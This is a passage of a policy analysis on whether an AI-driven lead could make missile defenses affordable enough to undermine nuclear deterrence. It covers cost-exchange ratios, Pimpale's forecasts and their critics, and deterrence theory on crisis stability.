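Ground-based interceptors have a much better cost ratio. Each costs about $70 million, so firing four or five at one warhead costs $280 million to $350 million. Against a missile with a single warhead and no decoys, the ratio is between 1.1 and 2.8. The comparison leaves out the cost of new radars and of defending more than one region, but it helps explain why Harrison would rather spend the money on ground-based interceptors.

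If the same missile carries nine decoys that the defender cannot tell from the warhead, the cost of engaging everything rises tenfold, to about $3 billion, while the attacker pays only for the decoys and gives up a little payload. Designing a balloon that fools modern sensors may be expensive, even though making one is cheap. A development program as expensive as the American one ($9.4 billion), spread over hundreds of missiles, would add tens of millions of dollars to the price of each, which is still far less than the defender would spend on extra interceptors. A state with only ten missiles would have to spread its development costs over those ten, so decoys might be a much worse bargain for it.

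**Anti-satellite weapons.** Speed's estimate of 40 to 1 against Brilliant Pebbles comes from three assumptions. A satellite cost $2 million, a ground-launched weapon to destroy it cost $0.5 million, and only a tenth of the satellites could reach the Soviet missiles when they flew. The cost-exchange ratio is

satellite cost / (share within reach × weapon cost) = 2 / (0.1 × 0.5) = 40

The attacker has to destroy only the satellites within reach, while the defender has paid for all of them. If the defense has to hit missiles before their motors burn out, the share of satellites within reach drops to 1 or 2 percent, and the ratio rises to between 200 and 400. In a slow war of attrition, the attacker has to shoot down satellites one by one wherever they are, so the ratio is 2 divided by 0.5, or 4.

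To estimate the weapon's price, Speed added $50,000 for a small rocket, $100,000 for a guidance system and $100,000 for a homing warhead, then doubled the total to allow for uncertainty. He thought the attacker had an advantage of more than 7 to 1 in launch weight for the same payload, because the attacker did not have to reach orbital speed.

Real anti-satellite weapons probably cost much more, as Stein and colleagues point out. Suppose the price were 40 times higher, or $20 million each, and the United States built CBO's constellation. It would have about $172 billion worth of satellites in orbit at any moment, with 20 of them within reach of a given missile field. Twenty weapons would cost $400 million, so the satellites in orbit would cost about 430 times as much as the weapons needed to open a gap. The attacker would have to hit every time and launch its missiles within minutes, before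 other satellites arrived. In a war of attrition, the two sides would be about even, with each $20 million weapon used against a $22 million satellite. The attacker's large advantage therefore depends on opening a temporary gap, which would be harder after a first strike.

The defender could protect each satellite with decoys of its own, and cheap launch would make them less expensive. Speed calculated that 45 one-pound decoys per satellite would bring the ratio to 1, and that about 110 would let half the satellites survive if both sides spent the same amount. Launching each decoy would have cost $6,700 in 1990, compared with about $230 at CBO's launch price. But he also noted that the attacker could counter the decoys cheaply by firing a dummy weapon in peacetime, waiting for the satellite to release them, and watching how they moved until it had identified the real satellite.

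### What each side can afford

Costlow argues that the cost-exchange ratio should not decide whether to build a shield. The United States buys aircraft carriers even though a $13 billion carrier is vulnerable to much cheaper weapons. If a defense stopped ten North Korean warheads on their way to American cities, nobody would complain that the interceptors had cost more than the missiles. He also points out that Nitze's test assumes the rival knows the true ratio and is willing and able to pay for more weapons.

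This is a good argument for defending against North Korea. The whole system in CBO's estimate would cost an average of about $60 billion a year, or around 5 percent of the $1.1 trillion Pentagon budget now before the Senate. North Korea's entire economy produces only tens of billions of dollars a year, so it cannot add ICBMs indefinitely, however favorable the cost ratio.

The argument is much weaker against larger rivals. The United States spends roughly three times as much on its military as China does, and more than six times as much as Russia. If each country devoted the same share of its military budget to the competition, the United States could keep up at a ratio of up to about 3 against China or 6 against Russia. Some of RAND's old estimates and the best case for ground-based interceptors against missiles without decoys fall within those limits, but a ratio in the hundreds exceeds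 them.

Russia and China might not have to spend anything at first. Costlow notes that senior Russian officials already say they can defeat American defenses, and uses this to question whether a shield would start an arms race. CBO agrees that either country's current missiles could overwhelm the $1.2 trillion system in its estimate, although the two countries might still build more to make sure.

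## Forecasts of what a large lead in AI could change

A cost-exchange ratio in the hundreds depends on both sides building rockets in much the same way. If only the defender could automate its engineering, its costs might fall while the attacker's stayed the same. Some writers expect an AI lead to have roughly this effect by the 2030s. Others think a rival could still retaliate even if the lead were large.

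### Pimpale's forecast

Govind Pimpale makes the most detailed economic case in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026). Pimpale is a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, and a former evaluator of AI systems. He lists six things a state would have to do to disarm a nuclear rival, including finding its submarines and mobile launchers and intercepting missiles that survive the first strike. He argues that these tasks are physically possible but have been too expensive. He thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold for the state that leads in AI.

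In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so missile defense is uneconomical. If AI cuts the cost of the interceptor to $100,000 while the rival still pays $1 million per missile, it makes sense to keep buying interceptors. But that is a hundredfold saving. The tenfold saving he forecasts would only bring the cost of the interceptor down to $1 million, the same as the missile.

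Pimpale imagines AI agents that do most office work and programming around the clock, while people run the experiments. He does not assume superintelligence or better robots. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a longer version of the argument, he expected AI to complete multi-day tasks independently by the early 2030s. This part of his forecast may come true early, since the best models already finish many software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. He is less confident about hardware design because he finds current models poor at physical reasoning.

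Applying the forecast to missile defense, he thinks AI could reduce the price of a ground-based interceptor from $70 million to about $3 million, and that 100,000 space-based interceptors might cost about $20 billion. He does not expect either kind to stop an intact arsenal, but he considers it plausible that after three to five years of construction, the defenses could stop the missiles that a first strike had missed.

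### How much of the price is intellectual labor

Pimpale supports the tenfold figure with the financial accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. They spent 28 to 48 percent of their money on research and development, and another 21 to 22 percent on sales and administration. He thinks AI could do most of this work. They spent the remaining 31 to 51 percent on producing and launching what they sold, which takes engineering, physical labor and purchased parts.

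Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science, gives the overall saving when only part of a cost falls. If AI makes a share p of the cost s times cheaper, the total becomes cheaper by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Even if research, sales and administration became free, the companies' costs would fall by a factor of only 2 to 3.2. A tenfold reduction would also require production and launch costs to fall by 68 to 80 percent.

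Pimpale's best reason to expect this is that the price of a purchased part includes its supplier's intellectual labor. A star tracker, a camera used to determine a satellite's orientation, can cost more than $100,000, although its physical components may cost only a few thousand. Most of the difference pays for research and qualification testing, and those costs are spread over few units. He expects even larger savings on weapons, because contractors must produce more paperwork and hire people with security clearances.

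Qualification testing includes shaking and heating real hardware, which AI can plan but not replace. A country that ordered tens of thousands of star trackers could spread the research cost over many more units even without AI, and so could a rival with large factories.

### Testing the $100,000 interceptor

Pimpale's example compares one interceptor with one missile, but a defense in orbit needs hundreds of satellites for each missile in a salvo. At the Congressional Budget Office's ratio of 780 satellites per missile, a defender paying $100,000 per satellite would spend $78 million to engage a $1 million missile. To break even, each satellite would have to cost less than $1,300.

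However, a real intercontinental missile costs far more than $1 million, and correcting that figure helps Pimpale's case. The table uses a rough range of $125 million to $250 million, taken from an old estimate by Roger Speed. Every row except the first also includes the replacements needed over 20 years, which raise the total from 780 satellites to about 3,000.

| Case | Missile price | Satellites | Cost at $100,000 each | Cost-exchange ratio | Break-even price per satellite |
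|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pimpale's missile, no replacements | $1 million | 780 | $78 million | 78 | $1,300 |
| Pimpale's missile | $1 million | 3,000 | $300 million | 300 | $330 |
| Cheaper real missile | $125 million | 3,000 | $300 million | 2.4 | $42,000 |
| More expensive real missile | $250 million | 3,000 | $300 million | 1.2 | $83,000 |
| Same missile, one shot instead of two | $250 million | 1,500 | $150 million | 0.6 | $167,000 |
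| Same missile, 100-second burn | $250 million | 12,000 | $1.2 billion | 4.8 | $21,000 |

With a realistic missile price, the defense nearly breaks even. Because its military budget is larger, the United States could afford ratios of 1.2 to 2.4 against either rival. The one-shot case would need an interceptor that almost never missed. The last row uses the fourfold increase that the constellation formula gives for China's Hami silo field when burn time falls from 190 seconds to 100.

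The harder question is whether a satellite could cost $100,000. CBO estimates $22 million, so a tenfold saving would reduce the cost to $2.2 million, with a cost-exchange ratio between 26 and 53. Pimpale starts from the 1980s price of Brilliant Pebbles, about $0.9 million to $1.5 million in today's money. Stein and colleagues also use a price in this range, but as a best case that they think is unlikely. They found that comparable hardware cost much more. The kill vehicle on a current ground-based interceptor costs about $60 million, and NFIRE, a 2007 satellite that tested related technology without carrying an interceptor, cost more than $110 million. Both were made in small numbers, so mass production would lower their prices.

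Pimpale also assumes the price of a light satellite but the weight of a heavy one. The designers of Brilliant Pebbles expected each to weigh about 40 to 50 kg, but he uses 1,000 kg. Most of the extra weight is propellant, which is cheap, but the satellite would also need larger motors and tanks.

Launching a 1,000 kg satellite adds $100,000 at the $100 per kilogram that Pimpale hopes for, which doubles the ratios in the table. At the roughly $4,200 per kilogram that SpaceX's Falcon 9 customers pay, launch adds $4.2 million and raises the ratio against a real missile to between 52 and 103.

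Faster interceptors would not necessarily help. Stein and colleagues compared speeds of 4, 6 and 8 km per second and found that the fastest interceptors needed the smallest constellation but cost the most in total, because each required a large booster. Faster decisions would not help much either. Stein and colleagues infer that CBO assumed a release time of about 15 seconds, and cutting this to zero in the Hami calculation reduces the constellation by only about a seventh.

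The result also depends on where the missiles are. Widely scattered missiles are cheaper to engage, but a surviving submarine fires all its missiles from one place. Pimpale considers salvos the most serious weakness of a space-based defense and assumes that a submarine fires about one missile a minute. A satellite stays within reach for at most about two and a half minutes, so the same interceptors would have to stop two or three missiles. But in August 1991 a Soviet submarine fired 16 missiles in less than four minutes. At that rate, the interceptors would have to stop about ten.

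A rival could also launch rockets without warheads. If a convincing dummy cost a tenth as much as a real missile, the defender would have to spend 12 to 24 times the dummy's price to counter each one added to the salvo, even if satellites cost only $100,000 each.

### Cheaper interceptors on the ground

Pimpale's forecast is more promising for ground-based interceptors, because they do not spend most of their time over the wrong part of the world. At $3 million each, firing four or five at a warhead would cost $12 million to $15 million. Against a missile with one warhead and no decoys, the cost ratio would be between 0.05 and 0.12, so the defense would easily pass Nitze's test.

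Other costs would then dominate. Pimpale notes that each interceptor now sits in a silo that costs about $21 million, and he does not expect AI to make digging and concrete much cheaper. Adding the cost of these silos raises the ratio to between 0.4 and 1. Nine convincing decoys per warhead would raise it a further tenfold. He suggests grouping interceptors in shared batteries, with tens of small kill vehicles on each interceptor. The Pentagon once explored kill vehicles as light as 10 pounds.

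He thinks such a defense could very likely handle 20 missiles with 16 warheads each. Suppose those 320 warheads came without decoys and the defense aimed ten kill vehicles at each, with the 55 percent hit rate of past tests. If the misses were independent, an average of 0.1 warheads would get through. But if the defense had a 1 percent chance of misidentifying or losing track of each warhead, an average of about three would get through, however many kill vehicles it fired.

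Pimpale proposes identifying the warheads with lasers in space. A short pulse would vaporize a thin layer of each object's surface, and the escaping vapor would push the object slightly. The same push would change the speed of a half-kilogram balloon 1,000 times as much as that of a 500 kg warhead. The change in speed would reveal the object's mass, which existing sensors cannot measure directly, and the method would take less energy than destroying the warhead. But a laser would have to hit hundreds or thousands of objects within about 20 minutes while other sensors measured how each one moved. No country has deployed such a system.

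### Larger claims about superintelligence

Other forecasts assume much more capable AI. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang. The paper defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It argues that a state with sole control of superintelligence could gain a strategic monopoly, possibly by inventing a defense that made its rivals' missiles useless. Hendrycks told the Lawfare podcast that a good missile shield would be "totally destabilizing" because it would weaken the other side's second strike.

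They argue that superintelligence could speed up research on every kind of weapon at once, so nobody can safely assume that today's obstacles will last. They do not offer an engineering design for the shield. They also expect rivals to recognize the danger and sabotage a leading AI project, which might end the AI lead before it produced a shield.

*The Free World Must Prevail*, from former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, similarly draws on history to suggest that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as American technology was against Iraq in 1991, when the ground war lasted 100 hours. It also cites Israel and its allies stopping "99%" of about 300 Iranian missiles in April 2024. That interception rate includes slow drones and cruise missiles, and outside analysts' estimates for ballistic missiles alone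 were much lower. Iraq's defeat shows how a technological lead can win a conventional war, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the war does not show whether such a lead can stop nuclear retaliation.

Goldstein and Salib are unsure whether AGI would break deterrence. They warn that people often underrate AI, but also often imagine a godlike AI for which nothing is too difficult. Nuclear weapons might resist interference partly because they are so simple. The first bombs contained no computers, and long-range missiles can work with technology from the 1950s. A desperate state could also threaten to explode a hidden stockpile on its own territory and cause a nuclear winter, which no missile defense could prevent. This threat is probably weaker than they suggest, because in most models the cooling comes from the soot of burning cities. Bombs set off in a remote area would cause much less cooling,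 though they could still spread dangerous fallout.

The 2026 essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* emphasizes speed, predicting that AI will compress decades of military advances into a few years. As an illustration, it imagines the United States acquiring modern ICBMs in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers. The temptation to strike first would have been strong, but in reality each advance came slowly enough for the other side to adjust. The essay still identifies three serious problems for a missile shield: the cost of scaling it up, the years needed to build it, and nuclear weapons that do not arrive by missile. Like Pimpale, it concludes that a shield would be more useful for stopping the remnants of an arsenal.

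### The case that retaliation would survive

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani make the opposing case in an interview with 80,000 Hours. They agree that AI could help missile defense by predicting trajectories, speeding up decisions, combining sensor data, and perhaps finding materials for lighter and more agile interceptors, but they doubt that these gains would be enough to neutralize nuclear retaliation.

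A defense would still have to track hundreds of objects moving at about 20 times the speed of sound and hit them within half an hour. Its software would need data about decoys, and rivals have strong reasons to hide or falsify that data. Winter-Levy also points out that a missile defense takes years to build and that rivals would respond in the meantime.

A rival could respond in many ways that do not require advanced AI. It could launch more missiles at once, add decoys, attack from unexpected directions, or attack the defense itself. To protect its launchers from a first strike, it could cover roads with netting, build fake vehicles, or drive the launchers faster. A rival with good but second-best AI would have more options. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes an argument by Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, that AI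 could make military deception more effective and act as a "fog of war machine." For missile defense, this could mean using AI to design decoys that fool the defender's classifiers.

Pimpale answers that the leader could develop a response to each countermeasure faster than the rival could adapt. That is plausible when both sides are changing software, but less convincing when the rival has already installed its countermeasure. If the rival's missiles have fast-burning motors, for example, the defender needs more satellites, however quickly it can redesign them.

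Even a perfect missile defense would leave other ways to deliver a nuclear weapon. Winter-Levy mentions Russia's long-range nuclear torpedo and other underwater vehicles that submarines could release near ports. A state could also hide small nuclear devices in enemy territory before a war. He compares this to Ukraine's recent attack on Russian airfields with weapons it had smuggled deep into the country. Smuggling nuclear weapons would risk discovery and accidents, so a government would probably try it only if it had lost confidence in its missiles.

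Their last argument is that leaders might not act on such an advantage. Lalwani asks what a president would do if told that an AI had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would probably wonder whether the AI was right, and nobody could test the full operation in advance. A claim that a shield would stop every surviving warhead would raise the same doubts. Winter-Levy adds that the United States did not use its nuclear monopoly after 1945 to attack the Soviet Union, partly because its leaders did not think the public would tolerate it.

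A shield might still give its owner leverage without a war. Pimpale describes a scenario where the leader builds it openly and the rival gives in because it sees no chance of retaliating. That avoids the risk of a first strike, but the rival would have to believe the shield would work even though it had never faced a nuclear attack.

### Design time and building time

Pimpale accepts that even an infinitely capable AI could speed up a project only so far, because it would have to wait for people to run experiments. Under Amdahl's law, a ten-year program that is half design, analysis and paperwork would still take five and a half years if AI did that half ten times faster, and five years if AI did it instantly.

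AI could probably speed up design, software, simulation and production planning. It could also find faults in test data and suggest which experiment to run next. The physical work for Pimpale's 100,000 interceptors would be harder to compress:

- **Propellant.** Lighter hardware would need proportionally less fuel, but the rocket equation would still apply.
- **Launches.** The interceptors would weigh about 100,000 tons. Carrying them would take about 5,700 flights of a reusable Falcon 9, which flew fewer than 200 times in 2025. If SpaceX's Starship carries 100 tons, it would need 1,000 flights to build the constellation and about 200 a year to replace satellites that wear out.
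- **Factories.** Finishing the interceptors in four years would mean making nearly 70 a day. In 2025 the Pentagon planned to buy only a few dozen THAAD interceptors in the following year. Pimpale calls mass production the central technical uncertainty, because it relies on practical knowledge that may not be written down.
- **Realistic trials.** At one test a day, the 8,500 consecutive successes needed to demonstrate a near-perfect defense would take 23 years.

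There is only indirect evidence from 2025 and 2026 on how much automated thinking speeds up physical projects. Pimpale relies on company accounts and a 2021 index of how exposed each industry is to AI, which puts aerospace manufacturing in the 70th percentile. He gives no example of AI greatly shortening the development of a missile or satellite. Golden Dome has tested its software but has not flown any space-based interceptors, and rocket motor problems have delayed the Next Generation Interceptor.

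Prices have not started to fall either. According to Stein and colleagues, the Navy's SM-3 Block IIA cost about $27 million before fiscal 2025 and will cost nearly $30 million in fiscal 2027. SpaceX raised the price of a dedicated Falcon 9 launch to $74 million in early 2026. These prices partly reflect demand, since a Falcon 9 launch reportedly cost SpaceX as little as $15 million in 2024. The tenfold saving is still an extrapolation from office work, though AI tools for hardware engineering are newer than those for programming, so their effects may come later.

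Adjusted for inflation, putting a kilogram into orbit cost about $37,000 in 1990, nearly nine times what Falcon 9 customers pay now. Breaking Defense's *Golden Dome's need for more SBIs may moot savings from lower launch* (2025) reports the Congressional Budget Office's warning that two changes could push the cost of space-based interceptors (SBIs) back up: North Korea has built more and better missiles, and the United States now also wants protection from much stronger rivals.

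### If AI advances within months

Lalwani and Winter-Levy concede that a very fast takeoff, in which AI goes from below human ability to far above it in weeks or months, could change their conclusion. Lalwani says it "could really change the calculus" on nuclear deterrence. Both advise governments to prepare for it even if they think it unlikely.

Winter-Levy argues that the outcome depends on whether AI produces military advantage faster than the threatened states can adapt. If it does, their weapons may be vulnerable for a time. Even then, he thinks, AI would be limited by the laws of physics, and armed forces would need time to test equipment, change their plans and persuade leaders to act.

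He also distinguishes advances that rivals can see from those they cannot. A country might suddenly get much better at analyzing intelligence it already collects, and its rivals might not notice. They would notice a country building a huge missile defense and would have more time to respond.

If the United States had already put several thousand interceptors in orbit to defend against North Korea, a new AI system could improve their tracking and targeting overnight through a software update that Russia and China could not observe. The update could not put more interceptors within reach of a missile field, but it could make those already there much more effective. China and Russia might therefore worry about a limited constellation long before it could stop their missiles.

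### Conditions for an AI lead to succeed

An AI lead would have to do much more than lower the price of an interceptor. For it to cancel a major rival's retaliation through missile defense, all of these conditions would have to hold:

- The lead lasts long enough to build the defense. Pimpale estimates that the United States is about seven months ahead of China in AI, while construction would take three to five years.
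- The savings extend to materials, factories and launches.
- The rival cannot copy, steal or buy the same tools. If both sides' costs fell tenfold, the cost-exchange ratio would not change. If the leader's fell tenfold and the rival's threefold, it would improve by a factor of only 3.3.
- The rival does not sabotage the AI project or adapt its missiles while the defense is going up.
- A first strike destroys most of the arsenal, and the surviving missiles are few and far apart.
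- The defender can identify nearly every warhead or afford to shoot at every object.
- Separate defenses stop bombers, cruise missiles, torpedoes and smuggled bombs.
- The leader's government trusts the whole system without having seen it work in a realistic trial.

If each of the eight conditions had an independent 80 percent chance of holding, the chance of all eight holding would be about 17 percent. The 80 percent is only an illustration, and the conditions are not independent. A sufficiently powerful AI would make several of them more likely at once, and a rival with strong AI would make several less likely.

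The conditions are therefore hardest to meet against China. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that the United States probably could not overcome China's deterrent, because China's own AI industry would help it adapt. It considers the smaller nuclear powers much easier to disarm, since they have fewer warheads and depend more on other countries.

Russia has far more warheads than China but almost no AI industry. The essay predicts that Russia would lose influence mainly because its economy would fall behind, which could happen without a missile shield. Pimpale thinks Russia's military would have to use openly available models several years behind the best. The gap might be smaller, because the best open models, which are Chinese, currently trail the leading American ones by months.

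## Deterrence theory on the effects of a working shield

If a state overcame the problems of cost, decoys and testing and built a working shield, its people would be safer from some attacks. But since the 1950s, many deterrence theorists have argued that such a shield could also make nuclear war more likely. They compare the number of warheads the shield can stop with the number a rival could still launch after absorbing a first strike.

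### How vulnerability came to look useful

The theory grew out of a worry that American bombers could be destroyed on the ground. In 1954 RAND analysts wrote that a vulnerable Strategic Air Command, the bomber force that would carry out retaliation, was "an urgent invitation" to attack. An enemy has a reason to strike vulnerable weapons early, and their owner has a reason to use them before they are destroyed.

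In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), the economist Thomas Schelling examined how this pressure could build between two rational players who both understood their situation. Each side fears an attack and knows that the other does too. Because a frightened rival is more likely to attack, each side's fear adds to the other's, and a small initial chance of war could multiply. Schelling wanted both sides to have weapons that would survive an attack, so that their leaders could risk waiting. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War* he called for forces that "do not have to go off like a match" in a fireworks factory when warning lights flash. The goal is crisis stability, in which neither side gains by striking first in a crisis.

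Bernard Brodie, another early theorist, was also skeptical of shields. He thought that hardening and dispersing weapons was a better use of money than interceptors. He also feared that a side confident in its shield might strike first, or that its enemy might attack before the shield was finished. *Missile Defense Reimagined*, an article by Deaile from the US Air Force's Air University, applies Brodie's ideas to Golden Dome.

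The political scientist Robert Jervis explained why a shield over cities looks threatening even though it cannot hurt anyone by itself. A medieval fortress protected its owner without endangering the neighbors, but a nuclear power's safety depends on being able to punish an attack. A missile that can only retaliate against cities is therefore a defensive weapon, while a shield over cities is an offensive one because it would free its owner to attack. According to *Variable MADness*, Jervis and fellow political scientist Charles Glaser regarded mutual vulnerability as "a fact, not a policy." Once both superpowers had secure forces, either could offset the other's large effort to escape retaliation with a modest effort of its own.

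American planners had reached a similar conclusion about costs in the 1960s. Glenn Kent, an Air Force general, spent most of a year studying every kind of program that might limit damage from a nuclear attack, from interceptors to fallout shelters. In his memoir, *Thinking About America’s Defense*, he recalls finding that an enemy could overwhelm such programs for less than they cost.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 put this reasoning into law by banning nationwide defenses. Each side could defend its capital and one missile field with up to 100 interceptors at each, until a 1974 amendment limited each side to one site. Trachtenberg, who criticizes this approach in *Defending America* (2025), says the treaty was meant to codify a "mutual hostage relationship." If each side's cities were open to retaliation, neither could gain by attacking, and neither needed more missiles to get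 through a shield. The Heritage Foundation's *Basing Deterrence on Strategic Defense* and other critiques of the 1980s also rejected this reliance on offensive weapons.

### A shield that stops 100 warheads

If a shield can stop 100 warheads and a rival has 600 that can reach the owner's territory, 500 arrive when the rival strikes first with all of them. If the owner strikes first and destroys 540, the rival can fire back only 60, and the shield stops them all. The table shows how many warheads arrive for other combinations, assuming the shield works perfectly up to its limit.

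| Warheads the rival fires | Shield stops 20 | Shield stops 100 | Shield stops 300 | Shield stops 700 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 (rival strikes first) | 580 | 500 | 300 | 0 |
| 300 (left after the owner's first strike) | 280 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| 150 (left after the owner's first strike) | 130 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 (left after the owner's first strike) | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The shield that stops 100 warheads intercepts more when the rival strikes first (100) than when the owner does (60), but it helps the owner more in the second case. Cutting the rival's first strike from 600 warheads to 500 would leave the owner's country ruined about as thoroughly. Cutting the rival's retaliation from 60 to zero would prevent a catastrophe that no government would accept, and a leader might see that as a victory. The shield therefore makes striking first look like a way to escape a disaster that the owner would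 otherwise face whoever struck first.

The shield's owner is tempted to strike first only when the shield can stop every warhead that would survive a first strike but not the full arsenal. If 60 warheads survive, a shield that stops 20 lets 40 through. If 150 survive, a shield that stops 100 lets 50 through. The rival can therefore remove the temptation by hiding or hardening more of its weapons, even if it builds no new ones. A shield that stops 700 warheads, enough for the full arsenal, protects its owner whoever fires first, so striking first adds no protection, but the rival then has no missile deterrent at all.

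Against Russia's or China's arsenal, a shield of this size would work only if a first strike had already destroyed the great majority of the warheads. Russia has about 1,600 warheads on deployed land- and submarine-based missiles, and the attacker would have to destroy 94 percent of them to leave no more than 100. China has about 480 warheads for its long-range missiles, so the attacker would have to destroy 79 percent. Russia's newest missile submarines can each carry about 96 warheads, so if two survived, about 90 warheads could get past the shield.

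Small imperfections in the shield also matter. If each of the 60 surviving warheads had an independent 1 percent chance of getting through, the shield's owner would have a 45 percent chance of losing at least one city. At 5 percent, an average of three warheads would get through. A cautious leader would find these odds unattractive, but in a crisis the alternative might be an attack with all 600 warheads.

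### Why both sides might move first

A working shield makes an ambiguous warning more dangerous because it lowers the probability of attack at which its owner would do better to strike first. Suppose the owner's leaders rate a full attack on their country as a loss of 100. Without a shield, a first strike that left the rival with 60 warheads would still bring a loss of perhaps 90, so striking would be the better choice only if they put the chance of being attacked above 90 percent. If the shield reduced that loss to 20, counting warheads that got through and the other harms of war, the threshold would fall to 20 percent. These numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out every moral and political restraint.

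The rival has a weaker incentive to strike first. A first strike could deliver 500 warheads instead of none, but it would not save the rival's own people, because the shield owner's submarines would still retaliate. The rival would have a good reason to strike only if it thought war was almost certain, or if it could destroy much of the owner's attacking force before launch.

The rival could instead prepare to launch on warning, which means firing as soon as sensors report incoming missiles. If it launched 300 warheads before the attack landed, 200 would get past the shield. This would restore its deterrent, but a false alarm could then start a war. The shield's owner would also see the rival's missiles on alert and have more reason to fear an attack. Schelling's multiplier, in which each side's fear of attack increases the other's, could then operate even if neither government wanted to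 fight.

### Danger while the shield is going up

A rival can count the satellites and interceptor sites as they appear. If it expects the shield to work in five years, it knows that threats it can make today may soon be empty, which gives it a motive to act before the shield works.

An outright attack would be the most destructive choice and probably the least likely, because the rival would suffer retaliation now to avoid a danger that might never come. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities before its first test in 1964 but decided against it, even though China could not yet have retaliated with nuclear weapons. To attack, a government would have to be convinced that the shield's owner planned to attack it or to dictate terms it could not accept.

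Coercion and sabotage are easier to imagine. The rival could force a crisis over disputed territory while its nuclear threats still worked, or demand that construction stop. It could also attack the program's computers or disable satellites a few at a time, hoping the shield's owner would not start a nuclear war over machines. The owner might mistake such sabotage for the first stage of a larger attack, since a rival would also disable satellites to open a path for its missiles.

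The shield's owner would also face a deadline. If the shield began working in the fifth year and the rival expected to deploy missiles in the eighth that could defeat it, the owner's advantage would be greatest for about three years. Some of the owner's advisers might argue for using the advantage before it disappeared.

Deaile suggests avoiding these pressures by keeping any interceptors that could block a major power's retaliation secret until they are working and "irreversible." But he points out that little in orbit goes unnoticed. Software improvements would be easier to hide, but a rival that discovered one might suspect others that did not exist.

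Some analysts of the Strategic Defense Initiative thought that both superpowers could move to strategic defenses safely. In *Strategic Defenses and the Transition to Assured Survival*, Kent and DeValk (1986) described conditions under which neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would have a great incentive to strike first during the transition. They considered a stable transition less likely if the defenses were vulnerable to attack, or if both sides kept adding weapons that could destroy hardened targets but did not make their own forces harder to destroy. Both problems are present today, since interceptors in low orbit are easy to find and the major powers have missiles accurate enough to threaten silos.

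### What leaders believe, and how they might use AI

Leaders would act on what they believed the shield could do. If a rival overestimated a poor shield, it might put its missiles on alert or try to attack before the shield was complete. If the owner overestimated its own shield, it might start a war and learn of its mistake only when warheads got through. If a rival dismissed a good shield, the shield would give its owner little influence before a war, though it would still save lives during one.

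The rapid progress of AI could make these misjudgments more likely. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) writes that people often expect too much of a new technology at first, then trust it too little after it disappoints them, and only later judge it accurately. He thinks the first stage is the most dangerous for nuclear stability. During the 2003 war in Iraq, for example, misplaced confidence in the Patriot system's ability to tell friend from foe led to deadly friendly fire. A shield that depends on AI could enter service before leaders have enough experience to judge it.

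Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, also argues that states confident in their second strike are less likely to use AI in dangerous ways. They can wait for people to check a warning because they would still be able to retaliate afterward. A state that expects to lose its weapons or leaders within minutes has more reason to automate early warning, give local commanders launch authority in advance, or put nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles. He suggests that vulnerable powers such as North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, may be more tempted than others to take these steps.

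The Soviet Perimeter system is a precedent from before modern AI. By most accounts, it was designed to check whether the General Staff was still responding after a nuclear attack and, if not, to pass launch authority to local commanders and send out the launch order by rocket. Accounts disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully deployed.

Horowitz writes about AI that could find submarines and mobile launchers, not about missile shields. But a shield would similarly reduce a rival's confidence in its ability to retaliate, by lowering the number of warheads it expected to deliver. Horowitz expects authoritarian rulers, who often distrust their own soldiers, to be more willing to automate, so the effect might be worst in Russia, China and North Korea.

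An AI warning system could cause an accident by reporting an attack that isn't happening. Engineers would have to train it mostly on simulated attacks, since there are no real examples of a large nuclear strike. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. A future officer might defer to a system with a reputation for being better than people, or a government might remove the officer altogether to save time.

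Horowitz also gives reasons to expect restraint. Armed forces want weapons that work, and leaders want to keep control of nuclear decisions. AI could give leaders more time to think by recognizing a launch sooner. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. But Horowitz warns that countries less secure in their second strike may be less willing to make such agreements, so a working shield could make it harder to extend the commitment to human control.

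### The case for building one anyway

Supporters of missile defense think this theory gives too much weight to one kind of war. National Institute for Public Policy (2022) objects that it presumes "the overriding caution of all rational leaders" who are vulnerable to each other. A leader might be reckless, receive bad information or lose control of some weapons. If deterrence failed for any of these reasons, a country that had chosen to remain undefended could not stop the incoming missiles.

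Small and accidental launches are the easiest case for missile defense. A shield that stopped even one missile launched by mistake could save a million lives and might also prevent a war of revenge. Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, concluded that American and Soviet defenses could handle accidental, unauthorized and third-country attacks without being strong enough to undermine stability. The first phase of the American plan at the time seemed to exceed that level. Their analysis supports a shield with a firm upper limit, though a rival would need a way to verify that the owner was not about to exceed it.

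In *A Missile Defense Review for the United States* (2025), Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation imagines that China or Russia, losing a conventional war, fires about a dozen nuclear missiles at selected American targets. The attack would be large enough to shock Washington into giving way but small enough, the attacker hopes, to avoid full retaliation. Peters proposes a shield that can destroy at least 100 missiles. An attacker would then have to fire more than 100 to be sure of getting any through, which would almost certainly bring the massive response it wanted to avoid.

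This argument is strong because even an imperfect shield could remove an easy option. But in the worked example, a shield of this size could also defeat a weakened second strike. Peters intends it to stop a deliberate small attack, while a Russian or Chinese planner would have to consider what it could do after an American first strike. Neither side can build interceptors that work in only one of these situations, and the dispute is partly over which situation is more likely.

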